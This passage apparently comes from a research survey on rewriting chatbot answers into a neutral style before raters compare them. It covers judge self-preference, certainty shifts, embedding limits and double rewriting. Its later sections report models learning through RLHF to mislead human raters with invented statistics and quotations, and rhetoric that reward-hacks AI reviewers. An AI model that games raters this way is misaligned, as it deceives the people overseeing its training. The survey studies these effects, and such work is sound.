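DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers in a style described as "attractive" or "humorous", and the judges chose again.

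| Judge | Shared style | Bias before, in percentage points | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

The bias fell by 30% to 62% but never disappeared. Chen and colleagues used 500 prompts, so the change for the larger Qwen model is only about four verdicts and could easily be noise. The results for the two small judges are more convincing. Neither style was neutral, which suggests that a shared style can help even if it isn't plain.

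In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had judges compare answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts, where the right answer was known. Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. But when the judge paraphrased the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style, it chose its own wrong answers more often than before.

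Mahbub and Feng conclude that a judge picks the answer it agrees with once the styles match. Damage from rewriting could also have contributed, because the paraphraser rewrote only the rival's answer, which was correct in these cases. If their explanation is correct, human raters could do the same. After rewriting, a rater with a mistaken belief might more consistently choose the answer that repeats it, because the other answer could no longer benefit from better polish.

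In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) doubt that these experiments measured self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is better. They tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model, and judges often chose that one too. Across four earlier experiments, including both of those above, such uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The experiments still show that restyling answers changes a model's verdicts, but they are much weaker evidence about why it does.

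### The rewriter has a style of its own

A rewriter can only replace one style with another, and judges may like or dislike the new one. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The model received each paper with an AI-written review and was told to make the paper score better. AI reviewers then rated the new versions an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale, although nobody had run new experiments.

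Rewriting also raised the average similarity between two papers' opening sections by 6.5%. The rewrites contained more hedges, such as "may" and "typically", and more emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust". The rewriter sometimes invented interpretations of the results, so a change in style can't explain every gain.

In a pairwise comparison, a bonus that both texts receive equally cancels out, but a larger bonus for one side biases the result. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found signs that papers written by AI may already be close to the style that AI reviewers prefer, which would leave human papers more to gain from a paraphrase. If so, rewriting both texts in a comparison between human and AI writing would favor the human text, at least with an AI judge.

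The effect of rewriting also depends on which model does it. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR papers, which five AI reviewers then scored. Given the same instructions to strengthen the rhetoric, Opus raised scores by an average of 0.38 points and GPT-5.5 by 0.03.

Li and colleagues also varied six features of the writing, one at a time, in opposite directions. Versions with simple and sophisticated vocabulary and syntax scored only 0.01 points apart. Versions that stressed the paper's favorable comparisons scored 0.59 points higher than versions that played them down, and versions that described what was new boldly scored 0.54 points higher than versions that described it cautiously.

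This is a problem for neutral rewriting because emphasis is much harder to standardize than vocabulary. To equalize emphasis, the rewriter has to decide which of an answer's points deserve it, which is the rater's job. A stricter prompt, with instructions for reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment, lowered scores by 1.36 points on average, but the gap between the two ways of presenting evidence grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points.

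In the study, papers that an AI reviewer had first scored low tended to score higher after rewriting, and those it had scored high tended to score lower. This is weak evidence that rewriting hides the difference between good and bad work, because some first scores are low or high by luck, and a second score will usually be closer to the average even if nothing has changed. When Li and colleagues sorted the papers by human ratings instead, rewriting did not consistently help the weaker ones more.

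### From AI reviewers to human raters

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR papers in contrasting styles. All six AI reviewers scored the confident version above the hesitant one more often than below it, with ratios from 1.3 to 7.0. Whether the English resembled a native or a non-native speaker's made little difference, with ratios between 0.9 and 1.3. People may not share these preferences.

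An experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020), cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, found preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same abstract lower when it is in non-native-like English. If that holds up, people penalize a feature that the models nearly ignored. Confidence is also a poor example of pure style. The hesitant versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, so a careful reviewer might reasonably read them as making weaker claims.

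Adding hedges to the confident papers lowered their scores with all three reviewers tested, so the extra hedges probably aren't why Baumann and colleagues' rewrites scored higher.

A model judge may also be closely related to the rewriter, which a human rater can't be. Both of Baumann and colleagues' rewriters were GPT models, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores after a rewrite more than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues add that a trick that works on one human reviewer doesn't transfer to others, whereas a single rewrite raised scores across several models. That probably overstates how much people differ, since most of the raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment liked lists. Still, a group of human raters is likely to vary more than a few models trained on similar data.

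Findings about the texts carry over to human raters better than findings about how AI judges respond to them. Whether the reader is a person or a model, rewritten papers resemble one another more than the originals did, and two rewriters given the same prompt produce different prose. But people may not respond to that prose as models do. In *Review Arcade* (2026), automated, superficial edits raised AI reviewers' overall scores for 36% of papers. The paper calls for a study in which human reviewers read both the original and the edited versions. To test neutral rewriting, such a study would also need pairs in which both texts had been rewritten, since those are what a rater would see.

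## What rewriting changes or loses in the content

The more a rewriter changes an answer's style, the more chances it has to change the claims by accident. Some errors only make the text duller, but others make a correct answer wrong or a wrong one correct before raters see it.

### Kinds of error

These invented examples show the main kinds:

| Error | Original | Rewrite | Could it reverse a verdict on correctness? |
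|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty raised | The rash may be shingles. | The rash is shingles. | Yes, if the rash is something else |
| Certainty lowered | Penguins can't fly. | Most penguins can't fly. | Sometimes, if the other answer is firm and correct |
| Qualification dropped | You can return the shoes within 30 days if you haven't worn them. | You can return the shoes within 30 days. | Yes |
| Detail cut to fit a length | Take the 8:15 train and change at Crewe. | Take the 8:15 train. | Yes, if the user needs the detail |
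| Claim added | Paris hosted the Olympics in 1924. | Paris first hosted the Olympics in 1924. | Yes, because Paris also hosted them in 1900 |
| Mistake corrected | Five tickets at £18 each cost £80. | Five tickets at £18 each cost £90. | Yes, a wrong answer becomes right |
| Mistake hidden | 5 × £18 = £80, so you need £80. | You need £80. | Yes, if the rater would have spotted the bad sum |
| Voice flattened | Honestly, I'd bin that milk. | Throw the milk away. | No |

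Mistakes corrected by the rewrite are probably the hardest changes for a rater to notice, because a corrected sum looks like part of a good answer. A dropped condition may be easier to spot if it leaves a sentence that sounds too sweeping.

Neutral rewriting is meant to remove an answer's voice, so losing it is a problem only when raters are judging the voice too, as with a wedding toast.

### Shifts in certainty

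In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. At least half of the radiology sentences contained a marker of uncertainty, such as "suggests". GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with its paraphrase, without labels showing which was which, and picked the one that sounded more certain. It judged every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if it picked a different sentence each time.

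Depending on the model, paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific findings and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Across all the tasks in the study, which also included simplifying reports for patients and rewriting findings as news, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One rewrite said that a heart is a normal size, when the original said only that it "appears" normal in size. Llama 3.3, however, lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it.

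Belem and colleagues first asked the models only to paraphrase, then tried stricter prompts on the scientific findings. Telling the models to keep the meaning intact barely changed the share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the original, from 26.7% to 25.8%. When the prompt also told them not to add unsupported content or change the certainty, the share fell to 19.4%. With this prompt, about 40% of the paraphrases still differed in certainty from the original, with increases and decreases about equally common. Errors in both directions may partly average out on a leaderboard, but each one can still give a reward model a wrong label.

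Using a larger model does not reliably fix this problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the radiology sentences, compared with 29.1% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An evaluator might make rewrites reproducible by setting the rewriter to always choose the most likely next word, but that setting increased the distortion in this study.

Many of the shifts were probably too slight to change a vote. When 129 people judged 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts matched the group's average better than a typical person's did, so it was a reasonable substitute for human judges. But if people can barely agree on which of two sentences is more certain, a rater comparing whole answers will often miss the difference.

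The rates were lower for whole documents, which are closer to what a neutral rewriter handles. In academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. In full radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences. These figures are preliminary because Belem and colleagues had not checked the whole-document measure against human judgments, though they had done so for single sentences.

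### Changes to an argument

A rewriter can also alter what a text argues. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares human and model revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each draft, and the student revised it. The researchers later gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

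One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, prompted to revise the essay for grammar, reversed the first claim to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but deleted "perhaps". A rater would reasonably mark the revised argument down for contradicting itself, although the student's original was consistent.

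GPT-5-mini revised another essay with no limits on what it could change. The student had listed four objections to self-driving cars, including the learning curve and the harm to other industries. GPT-5-mini replaced them with a general remark that the technology was imperfect. The conclusion stayed the same, but a reader could no longer tell that the student had considered those objections.

The researchers measured the overall change with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers. The models moved the essays much further than the students did, and in a more uniform direction. According to the paper, this happened even when the models were limited to "minimal" edits. But the prompt for that condition told them to rewrite the essay and keep a similar word count, which allowed them to change every sentence. Without the expert's comments, this prompt moved the essays by 0.24 with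 GPT-5-mini and 0.35 with Gemini. A prompt that asked only for grammar revisions moved them by about 0.05 or less.

That gap is encouraging for neutral rewriting because it suggests that a narrow instruction can prevent most unwanted revision. Si and colleagues' prompt for research proposals forbids a long list of changes, which makes it much closer to the grammar condition than to the "minimal" one.

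Some of the expert's comments also complicate the comparison because they concerned claims, evidence and reasoning, so a model that followed them would have had to change the content. And the students knew what they had meant, which neither a model nor a hired editor could know. A better comparison for neutral rewriting would give a model and a professional copy editor the same finished answer and tell both not to change its claims.

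### Changes to voice

*Voice Under Revision* examines how rewriting affects style in more detail. Tom van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, under three prompts. He tracked 13 linguistic markers, including contractions, word length and punctuation.

When the prompt asked for an improved story with the same meaning, each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction in all three models. Contractions fell by 31% on average and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. A prompt that said only "rewrite" had nearly the same effect. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone made the changes about a third smaller on average.

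Most of these changes would be harmless, or even welcome, in a neutral rewrite, but the decline in causal connectives such as "because" and "therefore" could affect the content. This decline continued even under the voice-preserving prompt, while abstract nouns such as "situation" and "realization" became more common. In an answer to a factual question, "because" often shows which claim supports which. If a rewriter replaces "The bread didn't rise because the yeast was old" with "The bread didn't rise. The yeast was old", most readers will still make the connection, but they may miss such a connection in a long proof or a diagnosis.

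The stories were personal, and the prompts invited the models to revise freely, so the same decline may not occur in technical answers. An evaluator can check this by counting the causal words in a sample of answers before and after rewriting.

### Whether embeddings measure meaning

Van Nuenen also used embeddings, from the same model that *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used for some of its measurements, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He calculated cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The revised stories scored between 0.84 and 0.90 against their originals, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. He took this as confirmation that the models had changed the stories' form but left their content largely unchanged.

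Neither conclusion is safe, because embeddings respond to wording as well as to claims. Adeola (2026) tested this in *Focus On Facts* with 8,327 passages. A language model wrote two variants of each: a faithful rewrite in a different style, and a near-copy with one fact changed. One near-copy changed a study of a magnesium surface to a study of a beryllium surface. A small embedding model placed the false near-copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases. Average similarity to the original was 0.99 for the false copies and 0.83 for the faithful rewrites.

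The test was harsh because the faithful rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. But even in the quarter of cases where the rewrites added the least length, the false copies scored higher on average. After Adeola trained the model to put facts before wording, it ranked the faithful rewrite above the false copy only 29% of the time.

Embeddings are no better at detecting small changes in certainty. When Belem and colleagues had models raise or lower the certainty of scientific findings with as few edits as possible, the typical similarity to the original was still close to 1. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, and negating the sentence gave 0.98. The problem with negation is well known, but *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that hedging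 has received even less attention.

Embedding distance can therefore be large for a faithful rewrite and small for one that reverses a claim. The distances for the student essays show that the models revised more heavily than the students did, but not how often a revision changed what an essay claimed. The contradictory argument about self-driving cars is better evidence of damage, although it is only one example.

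### What readers tolerate

Human readers can tell a harmless change of wording from a harmful one. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues, 2026) asked people to judge how well rewrites of short texts preserved information, and how natural and concise they were. The raters generally accepted reordered sentences and substituted words, but strongly penalized even subtle changes of fact, changes in what the writer seemed to intend, and inferences that the original didn't support.

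This agrees well with the rough test of whether a reader would believe or do anything different. It also suggests that raters who see an original next to its rewrite can catch much of the damage. But raters in a pairwise vote on rewritten answers don't see the originals, so they can't penalize changes they don't know about.

The human study's results are qualitative, and the scores Tadimeti and colleagues report come from GPT-5-Chat. That model also generated the 93,000 examples used to train Phi Silica, Microsoft's small language model, so it may have given higher scores to rewrites that resembled its own.

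The paper's examples show that replacing a single word or name can change the meaning. Before this training, Phi Silica changed a company's record on "obligations" to its history with "debts", and changed A.A. to Al-Anon, a separate organization for the families of alcoholics. Even people who study rewriting can overlook such a change when the new wording sounds better. After training, the model turned "Not Interchangeable" into "Incompatible", which the paper counts as more expressive vocabulary. But two spare parts can be compatible with the same machine without being interchangeable with each other.

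### Rewriting twice

A rewriter often makes changes that nobody asked for, which is a problem for researchers who use rewriting to measure how a single feature affects a reward model's scores. If a rewriter adds lists to an answer and also fixes its spelling, a higher score could be due to either change.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, proposed rewriting the text a second time. Take an answer y that has no lists. The rewriter adds lists to produce y₁, and then removes them from y₁ to produce y₂. If R is the reward model's score, there are two ways to estimate the effect of lists:

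- **Single rewrite:** R(y₁) − R(y)
- **Double rewrite:** R(y₁) − R(y₂)

The single-rewrite estimate compares a text the rewriter has polished with one it hasn't. The double-rewrite estimate compares two polished texts, so the effect of the polish should cancel out.

Suppose that lists add 0.5 to the score, the rewriter's polish adds 0.3, and the original answer scores 2.0:

| Version | Has lists | Has the rewriter's polish | Score |
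|---|---|---|---|
| Original, y | No | No | 2.0 |
| First rewrite, y₁ | Yes | Yes | 2.8 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite, y₂ | No | Yes | 2.3 |

The single rewrite gives an estimated effect of 0.8 for lists. The double rewrite gives the right figure, 2.8 − 2.3 = 0.5. If an answer originally had lists, the rewriter removes them and then puts them back, and the estimate becomes R(y₂) − R(y₁). Averaging over many answers of both kinds gives the overall effect.

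Reber and colleagues proved that this average is correct under two assumptions:

1. The off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The rewriter must be as likely to correct a typo when it removes lists as when it adds them.
2. The off-target changes affect the score by simple addition. Correcting a typo must be worth the same amount whether or not the answer has lists, and whatever else stays fixed in the text.

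The researchers tested the method on film reviews by estimating the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should not change a review's score. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change its opening. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, without being asked. One review with typos scored −7.6, rose to −5.6 after the first rewrite and stayed at −5.6 after the second. For this review, the single-rewrite estimate is that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while the double-rewrite estimate is correctly zero. With more typos, the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong and the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

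### Why both answers need rewriting

The same reasoning applies to a pairwise vote. Suppose answer A is already in plain paragraphs, so the evaluator rewrites only answer B. Only B then gains 0.3 from the rewriter's polish. If the answers were otherwise equal, B would win about 57 votes in 100 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Rewriting both answers gives each of them the polish, even if one seemed not to need rewriting.

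A rough answer usually gains more from polishing than a smooth one. Say polishing adds 0.6 to the score of A, which is full of half-finished sentences, and 0.1 to the score of B, which was already well written. Rewriting then shifts the comparison by 0.5 in A's favor, enough for A to win 62 votes in 100 if the answers were equal before.

Whether this shift is an error depends on what the rewriter changed. If the rewriter only corrected A's spelling and completed its sentences, it removed only a disadvantage in presentation, as intended. But if the rewriter also worked out what a muddled step should have been, raters will credit A's model with reasoning it never gave.

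In an example from Reber and colleagues, a chatbot had replied that it wasn't sure what "task rabbit" meant and asked for clarification. GPT-4o was told to make the reply more positive and change nothing else, but it wrote a confident explanation of Task Rabbit, a service that connects people with helpers for various tasks. The reward model's score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The rewriter could not have added this information to a reply that already explained the service.

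A second rewrite doesn't reveal this kind of repair. When GPT-4o made the new reply negative again, the explanation stayed in, and the score was still 0.094. The repair cancels out when researchers compare two versions of one answer, because both contain it, but in a vote between two different answers it helps only one of them.

Reber and colleagues also found that when a text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they instructed it not to. Chatbot evaluators need the same instruction, because a good reply to a vague prompt is sometimes a question.

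Double rewriting has limits even for its original purpose. Lengthening an answer tends to add claims and shortening it tends to remove them, so the off-target changes may well depend on the direction, contrary to the first assumption. Repeated rewriting can also do more damage. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrase radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. For the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round, which suits the method better.

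The second assumption fails if the value of polish depends on the content. A confident tone may help a correct answer but hurt one that the rater can see is wrong. If so, making both answers equally confident doesn't cancel the effect of tone, because the effect isn't the same for both.

### Comparing claims

Since neither embeddings nor a second rewrite can guarantee that the content is intact, an evaluator has to check the claims themselves:

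1. List every claim in the original, along with its numbers, conditions and hedges.
2. Look for each one in the rewrite, and mark it as kept, changed or missing.
3. List the claims in the rewrite and look for each one in the original. Any without a match are additions.

A language model can do most of this work, but asking it for one overall judgment of similarity is not enough. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) compared documents before and after editing by breaking them into parts. For a recipe, the parts were steps, tips, and ingredients with their quantities. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowered the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg had no effect. General measures of similarity, including a judgment from GPT-5.4, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in these detailed scores.

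Laban and colleagues tested models by having them make an edit and then reverse it, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into several files and merging them again. A perfect editor would recover the original. After one round trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 94.3. After ten, their scores fell to 80.9 and 71.5. The documents were longer than most chatbot answers and the edits were harder than a change of style, so a neutral rewriter should do better. Newer models may also be more accurate, since the older GPT-5.1 scored 90.8 after one round trip. But the remaining errors tended to be rare and severe, which makes them hard to find by sampling.

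### Planting errors

Comparing claims can show that a rewriter corrected a mistake, but only if the checker recognizes the difference. A more direct test is to plant known errors in a set of answers and count how many remain after rewriting. These errors could be based on Adeola's instructions for making false near-copies: a wrong name or number, a reversed direction, "all" in place of "some", a cause swapped with its effect, or events in the wrong order. The set should also include unusual hedges and true but surprising claims, because a rewriter might replace these with something more familiar.

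Suppose the rewriter corrects 10 of 100 planted errors. If it corrects real mistakes at the same rate, 10% of the pairs with one right and one wrong answer will reach the rater as two right answers. Even a perfect rater would have to guess on those, and so would pick the originally right answer in only 95% of pairs overall. But planted errors may be cruder than models' own mistakes, and so easier to fix. Evaluators can also test the rewriter on real mistakes from earlier tests with known answers.

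The results should be broken down by type of error and by the model that wrote the answer. A rewriter that repairs 10% of every model's mistakes makes all the models look somewhat better, but one that repairs 20% of one model's mistakes and none of another's could change which of the two ranks higher.

### Spot checks by people

Someone should still compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals, as Si did for every human proposal in the research-idea study. If 2% of rewrites contain a serious error, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none, and an evaluator needs to check about 150 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

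A simple program can flag rewrites that have lost or gained a number, a "not", an "if" or a "may". People can then read all the flagged rewrites, plus a random sample of the rest to find out what the program misses.

More than one checker needs to compare a rewrite's certainty with the original's. In Belem and colleagues' study, three of the researchers labelled 150 pairs of sentences. Their agreement was about 0.74 for pairs whose certainty had been deliberately changed using a model, but only 0.22 for pairs whose certainty was supposed to stay the same. People seem to be better at recognizing a clear shift than at confirming that there wasn't one.

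When a rewrite fails a check, it is safest to repair it or run it again, because dropping the pair can introduce a new bias. Answers from a model that hedges carefully contain more hedges for the rewriter to lose, so more of them will fail. Dropping those pairs removes the answers in which that model was most careful.

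## Do raters judge correctness better after rewriting?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would have people judge the same answers in original and neutral form, with a record of which answers are correct. Each published experiment lacks part of this. For example, Wu and Aji's raters judged answers with known factual errors, but not neutral versions of those answers. There is only some simple arithmetic on when rewriting could help, and several studies that measured one part of the problem.

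### When rewriting could help

Take a pair of answers to one question, one right and one wrong. The rater can tell from the content which is right with probability k. Failing that, the rater follows style and picks the more polished answer, which is the right one with probability s. Accuracy on the original answers is

k + (1 − k) × s

If rewriting removes every difference in style, a rater who can't judge the content has to guess. Rewriting may also damage the content or make it easier to follow, which changes k to k′. Accuracy on the rewritten answers is

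k′ + (1 − k′) / 2

These invented values illustrate the formulas:

| k | s | Original answers | Rewritten, content intact | Rewritten, k lowered by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 76% | 70% | 67.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 58% | 70% | 67.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 96% | 95% | 92.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 93% | 95% | 92.5% |

If rewriting leaves the content intact, it helps only when s is below one half, meaning the more polished answer is usually the wrong one. When s is 0.6, polish is a weak but useful clue, and removing it lowers the first group of raters' accuracy by 6 percentage points. When s is 0.3, polish misleads them, and removing it raises their accuracy by 12 points. Damage to the content lowers accuracy by 2.5 points in both cases, so rewriting then helps only if s is below about 0.46.

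The last two rows describe raters who can nearly always tell which answer is correct, such as experts in the subject. They seldom rely on style, so removing it changes little, and if rewriting damages the content even slightly, they become less accurate than before.

Supporters of rewriting hope that raters will check plain answers more carefully, which could also raise k′ above k. But the effect would have to be large to make up for the lost clue. In the first row, the share of pairs in which raters see the truth would have to rise from 40% to more than 52%.

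An average value of s can also hide large differences between pairs. Suppose polish favors the right answer 90% of the time in half the pairs and 30% of the time in the other half. The average is 0.6, and raters with a k of 0.4 get 94% of the first half right and 58% of the second. Rewriting brings both figures to 70%. Overall accuracy falls from 76% to 70%, but a model can no longer win votes by polishing its wrong answers. A leaderboard operator might accept the lower accuracy for the sake of fairness, but a developer who only wants as many correct labels as possible would not.

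### Reversing which answer is longer

The closest thing to a test with people comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by asking for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision and reasoning. Practicing lawyers compared the documents in pairs and chose the higher-quality one 66.9% of the time, but the higher-quality document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs.

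To see how much length contributed, the researchers reversed the length difference in each pair. They kept the excellent document and had Claude write a longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 pairs again. They had chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time when it was longer, but chose it only 43.7% of the time when it was shorter.

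If length helped the excellent documents in the first round as much as it hurt them in the second, lawyers would choose them 57.0% of the time at equal length, plus or minus about 6 points. In the accuracy formula, this corresponds to a k of only 0.14. Equalizing length would have lowered the lawyers' accuracy by 13 points when the excellent documents were longer and raised it by 13 points when they were shorter.

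Quality in this experiment depended on what the researchers had asked Claude for, which is not the same as correctness. The longer weak documents were also new texts, and the extra 600 words in the example above may have contained useful analysis, so some of the lawyers who changed their minds may have been right to do so.

The size of the length gap seemed to matter little in the original comparisons. Lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. If people respond mainly to which answer is longer, halving the gap through rewriting may help very little.

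Lawyers also scored documents against a detailed list of criteria for each task. The better document scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. That is close to the 57% estimated for pairwise comparisons at equal length, so length may explain much of the apparent advantage of pairwise comparison.

Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the document intended to be higher quality 55.7% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with seven years or less. The senior lawyers may have paid less attention to length, or they may value a short document. The study's groups are small, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts and beginners judge quality by the same clues.

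### Tone as a clue to the truth

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* compares how many errors crowd workers noticed with how many the researchers found in a sample of the same answers. Hidden instructions told the chatbots to write in a particular manner. Leaving out answers in which the chatbot refused the request, the shares marked as containing a factual error were:

| Instruction to the chatbot | Crowd workers | Researchers |
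|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they marked far fewer errors than the researchers did and ranked the three tones in the opposite order. On these figures, a rater who trusted the more assertive answer would usually have trusted the one more likely to contain an error, so rewriting should help here.

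But the researchers checked only about 60 answers for each instruction, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, which is a difference in content that a faithful rewriter would preserve.

Complex language may have been a useful clue to correctness, since the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers than in the simple ones. This difference is even less certain. But if both patterns are real, standardizing tone and vocabulary together would remove a useful clue along with a misleading one.

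### Longer explanations and well-placed hedges

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied explanation length independently of correctness. In one experiment, 179 people read a chatbot's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one, and some with only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure".

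People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 54% of the time with long explanations and about 57% of the time with none. The difference is probably noise.

These raters had very little ability to judge the content. Most lacked specialist knowledge, and in the multiple-choice experiments they went along with the chatbot's answer 82% of the time. Cutting a long explanation to the length of a rival's would have removed one reason for their unearned confidence and barely reduced their accuracy. It would reduce accuracy more for raters who could follow the explanation and find a mistake in it.

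The chatbots' usual explanations gave people little idea of when to doubt an answer. People rated right answers higher than wrong ones about 59% or 60% of the time, whereas the models' internal probabilities, which people didn't see, were higher for right answers 75% to 78% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the hedging happened to match these probabilities, such as "I am not sure" accompanying a low-probability answer. In those cases people distinguished right answers from wrong ones significantly better.

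This was a simulation using ratings that people had already given, and in the multiple-choice experiments better expressions of doubt didn't lead people to choose better answers themselves. Still, a rater choosing between two answers could use such doubts, and a rewriter that made both answers sound equally certain would remove one of the few things that helped these people.

### Answers trained to convince

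The value of s can change when developers train models on votes, because a model can score better by making its wrong answers more convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed this with two small models of the time. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained one version of it with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments. The other model wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether the programs passed two simple tests.

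Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
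| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct, and raters didn't seem to put less effort into judging them afterwards. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540. This is some evidence that persuasive answers don't work mainly by discouraging raters from checking, although time is only a rough measure of care.

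After the second kind of training on passages, people judged wrongly 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Under the accuracy formula, this can happen only if s is below one half. At first sight, this is the strongest argument for neutral rewriting.

But much of what misled people was content. The trained model invented statistics and quotations, selected parts of the passage that supported a wrong answer, and argued for that answer consistently. A rewriter that followed its instructions would have to keep all of this. Rewriting might even make the untrained model's mistakes harder to spot. That model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error, and a rewriter could easily remove the contradiction.

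Rewriting looks more promising for programs. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied on running a few tests, which the programs often passed. Clearer code might have helped the students find the faults, as long as the rewriter didn't fix them.

### Which format exposes errors

The neutral format may affect how many mistakes raters find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats. These included ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller problems solved in order. They planted one error in each of 42 solutions and asked people to find it.

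People preferred solutions written as plans or as lists of smaller problems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also wrongly flagged more correct solutions in the formats they preferred, and they often trusted these formats highly but were unwilling to check them. GPT-5 wrote a separate solution for each format, so the reasoning may have differed as well as the layout. Even so, an evaluator choosing a neutral format would do better to count the errors raters find in it than to ask which format they like.

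*RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested whether rewriting answers brought a grader's scores closer to known grades, but the grader was a language model. Gemini 3 Pro had misgraded 72 mathematics answers by students by at least two points each. The researchers had each answer rewritten in a standard format with its logic unchanged, and Gemini graded it again. Its grades were still wrong by at least two points on 64 of the 72 answers.

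Untidy writing therefore doesn't seem to have caused most of these mistakes. Some of the eight improvements may be luck, since the researchers chose only answers that Gemini had graded incorrectly the first time. For the same reason, the test couldn't have shown whether rewriting turns correct grades into incorrect ones.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

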